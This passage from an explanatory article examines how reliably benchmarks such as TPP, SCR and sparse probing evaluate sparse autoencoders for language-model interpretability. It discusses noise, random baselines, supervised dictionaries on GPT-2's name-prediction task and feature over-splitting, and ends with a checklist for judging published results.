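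TPP scores were unrelated to recovery at the usual setting of $N = 10$, and they tracked recovery better on the control tasks than on the real ones. SCR looked acceptable at $N = 10$ but gave higher scores to worse autoencoders at $N = 500$. Chanin also used SCR to score a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and activations, and 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than it did at $N = 10$. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two removals to eliminate the misleading feature, so the remaining removals can only do damage.

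These correlations also depend on the synthetic data. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants, in which features fired more often, fired less often or varied more in strength. SCR's correlation at $N = 10$ ranged from $-0.10$ to 0.90. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so the exact values are unreliable, but a score that works on one set of features may fail on another.

### Noise and random baselines

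To measure noise, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one fixed autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders tested once each must differ by at least

$$\Delta^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, the smallest reliable difference at $k = 5$ was 0.008, on an average score of 0.80. For TPP at $N = 10$ it works out at about 0.04, which is more than the average score of 0.025.

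Chance differences between training runs add more noise. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders three times each and calculated 34 scores for them. The choice of autoencoder accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of the scores, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. In longer training runs, TPP with $N$ of 50 or more got worse as training went on, as did SCR at most settings for two of the four autoencoders. This casts doubt on both scores but isn't conclusive, since better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both, which seems right given SCR's result on the perfect dictionary and how weakly TPP at its usual setting was related to recovery.

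Sparse probing also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure whether features add the right vectors. Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained autoencoder, so that each feature fired at the right times but added the wrong vector. Its scores for sparse probing (0.857 against 0.858) and automated interpretability barely changed, because both depend only on when features fire.

Korznikov and colleagues used partly random autoencoders as a baseline on real activations. Training could adjust each dictionary direction only if it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These autoencoders almost matched fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on a test of editing facts, such as changing a city's country but not its language (0.73 against 0.72).

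The researchers conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But their baseline isn't fully random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some learned direction, far more than random directions in that model would have by chance. When they froze the directions completely, the sparse probing score still matched that of full training at one setting (0.70 for both), but the editing score fell to about 0.6. Their criticism is therefore stronger for sparse probing than for editing.

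### Features calculated from labelled text

It is harder to tell whether a ranking of methods would hold in a real model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) approaches this by calculating features for a task researchers already understand fairly well. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should predict "Mary". Earlier work had identified 26 attention heads that account for most of the model's behavior on this task. These heads use the receiver's name (Mary), the giver's name (John) and which of the two comes first.

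Makelov and colleagues labelled 20,000 sentences with these three attributes. The feature for "the receiver is Mary" at a given attention head is the average activation over sentences with that receiver, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{receiver}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{receiver}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

The attributes vary independently, so the effects of the giver and the order average out. Adding the sentence's three features to the overall average gives an approximation of its activation:

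$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{receiver}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}}.$$

Each feature is either on or off, with no varying strength, because Makelov and colleagues expected the features to work that way. Together, the features form a supervised dictionary, which three tests use as a standard for judging autoencoders.

The test of approximation replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. It also removes the reconstruction and keeps only what it missed, to see whether the preference disappears. Standard autoencoders did well on this test when trained on sentences from the task, but not when trained on general web text.

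The test of control changes one attribute at a time. To change the receiver from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtract the Mary feature and add the Anna feature. They then compare the model's prediction with its prediction when they insert the real activations from the same sentence with Anna as the receiver. In an earlier version of the study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that the two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time for every edit.

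For autoencoders, an algorithm chooses a few features to remove and add so that the result is as close as possible to the real activation. Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the original reconstruction the edit removes, because a dictionary with one feature for each combination of receiver, giver and order could make any edit by swapping one feature for another, even though it hadn't separated the attributes.

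The 2024 version concluded that autoencoders gave less control than the supervised features. After adding newer types, Makelov and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders with three active features were competitive, even when the edit changed only two features. However, these autoencoders were trained only on sentences from the task. In a different task, using a small model of children's stories, they tested TopK autoencoders trained on general stories and found that changing as many as eight features didn't match the supervised edits. The advantage of TopK over the standard type therefore appears in a real model, but the high scores may not carry over to general-purpose autoencoders.

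The interpretability test measures how closely each feature's activations match descriptions built from the three attributes, such as "the receiver is John and comes first". Many features matched a description with an F1 above 0.8. But a poor match wouldn't prove that a dictionary is wrong, because the model may not divide up the task as the researchers did. For example, it could represent a name as a large component for gender plus a small correction for the individual name. A dictionary with exactly those features would have low cosine similarities with the supervised features, yet allow edits that are almost as simple.

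### Occlusion and over-splitting

One attention head in layer 10 uses both names, and removing the information about either one changes the model's preference by about 0.5 logits. With the best settings, autoencoders had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for over 80% of receivers, but never for more than 10% of givers. The supervised features for receivers were slightly longer vectors than those for givers. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the receiver vectors in the activations, the autoencoders found more givers. They call this pattern occlusion and reproduced it with random vectors of similar lengths.

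The sparsity penalty may be part of the cause. Under the loss used earlier for a single feature of strength $a$, including the feature in the dictionary lowers the loss by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. If $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 0.25 for a feature of strength 1 and 0.09 for one of strength 0.8, so a feature that is a fifth weaker lowers the loss by only about a third as much. A closing-tag feature could be missing from a dictionary because a stronger HTML feature is active at the same positions, even if the model uses both. Testing on synthetic data in which all features have similar strengths would do little to reveal this problem.

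The autoencoders over-split the order of the names, often using ten or more features for it even though it has only two possible values. Each of these features fired on a small set of sentences and had no clear meaning, but ordinary feature splitting tends to produce narrower features that make sense. Training with different seeds or different data gave similar features more often than expected by chance, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation.

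Suppose an autoencoder splits a closing-tag feature into ten pieces, each of which fires on a different tenth of the tags and nowhere else. Each piece has perfect specificity but only 10% sensitivity, so its F1 is 0.18, and the autoencoder would fail a benchmark that requires a single matching feature. An investigator who tested the pieces separately might find that each has only one strength and always precedes the same 70/20/10 split, and so report ten narrow switches where the model has one. To guard against these errors, an investigator can group features with similar directions or effects, check whether the group covers every tag, and test whether swapping one member for another changes the prediction.

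Makelov and colleagues point out that the order of the names may not be part of the best sparse description of GPT-2's activations, so over-splitting there may not be a failure of the autoencoder. They therefore built a simple example in which each activation comes from one of two random clouds of points, so the natural dictionary has two features. A randomly initialised autoencoder with enough features could reach a lower loss than the two-feature dictionary, at any sparsity penalty and with any amount of data. The training objective can therefore favour splitting even when there are only two states.

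### What constructed tests can show

In that example, researchers know that the method produced the extra features, which they could not establish in GPT-2. *SynthSAEBench* makes a more general case for constructed tests. Its features are linear directions by design, the case sparse autoencoders are meant for, so a type of autoencoder that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model.

This argument works only if the constructed features are no harder to find than real ones. That is doubtful for Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data because its features interfere strongly with one another. It is less of a worry with *SynthSAEBench*, where simple classifiers trained with the true labels did better than the autoencoders in the original comparison.

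Constructed features may also be too easy, and then success on them proves little. Korznikov and colleagues reply that a more realistic test would only be harder. That is a reasonable defense of their overall finding, but less so of a ranking of autoencoders. For instance, the main advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders is in handling general and specific features that occur together, and a test with independent features can't show it.

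The most serious objection is that constructed features may differ in kind from those a model learns itself. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 about toy models and about features that researchers insert into real models. The experiments with planted habits support it, since the training method changed how easily tools found the same habit. Supervised dictionaries avoid the problem by using features the model learned itself, but the list of those features is only a well-tested hypothesis.

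*SynthSAEBench* provides useful but partial evidence that its results apply to real models, because they reproduce five patterns seen there, including the strengths and weaknesses of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders. However, those two patterns come from SAEBench, a suite that Chanin later found unreliable in places. On real activations, Chanin found that different SAEBench scores ranked four very different autoencoders in broadly similar orders (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of four similar ones were almost unrelated (0.08). Researchers can therefore check whether large differences between methods carry over to real models, but they don't yet have a good way to check small ones. It is reasonable to distrust a method that misses features a simple classifier can find, but a narrow win on constructed features is a poor reason to choose one method over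 another.

### A checklist for published results

- Does a perfect dictionary get the best score? If it doesn't, a higher score may mean worse features, as with SCR.
- How well do random and partly random autoencoders score? An interpretability score of 0.87 sounds impressive until one knows that directions kept close to random can reach it.
- Is the difference larger than the variation between repeated tests and repeated training runs? Otherwise another seed could reverse the ranking.
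- Did the researchers check both the directions of the features and when they fire? An autoencoder can get one right and the other wrong, and good reconstruction guarantees neither.
- Can a classifier trained on the true labels detect the feature? If it can't, the autoencoder may not be to blame.
- Did the researchers look for groups of features as well as single ones? A dictionary may have split one switch into many pieces.
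- Does the ranking survive changes to how often features fire, how strong they are or how the researchers planted them? A ranking that depends on one construction is unlikely to hold in a real model.
- Did the test include features like the one of interest? An average over thousands of features can hide a failure on rare ones, and synthetic activations can't show whether a feature affects the next token.
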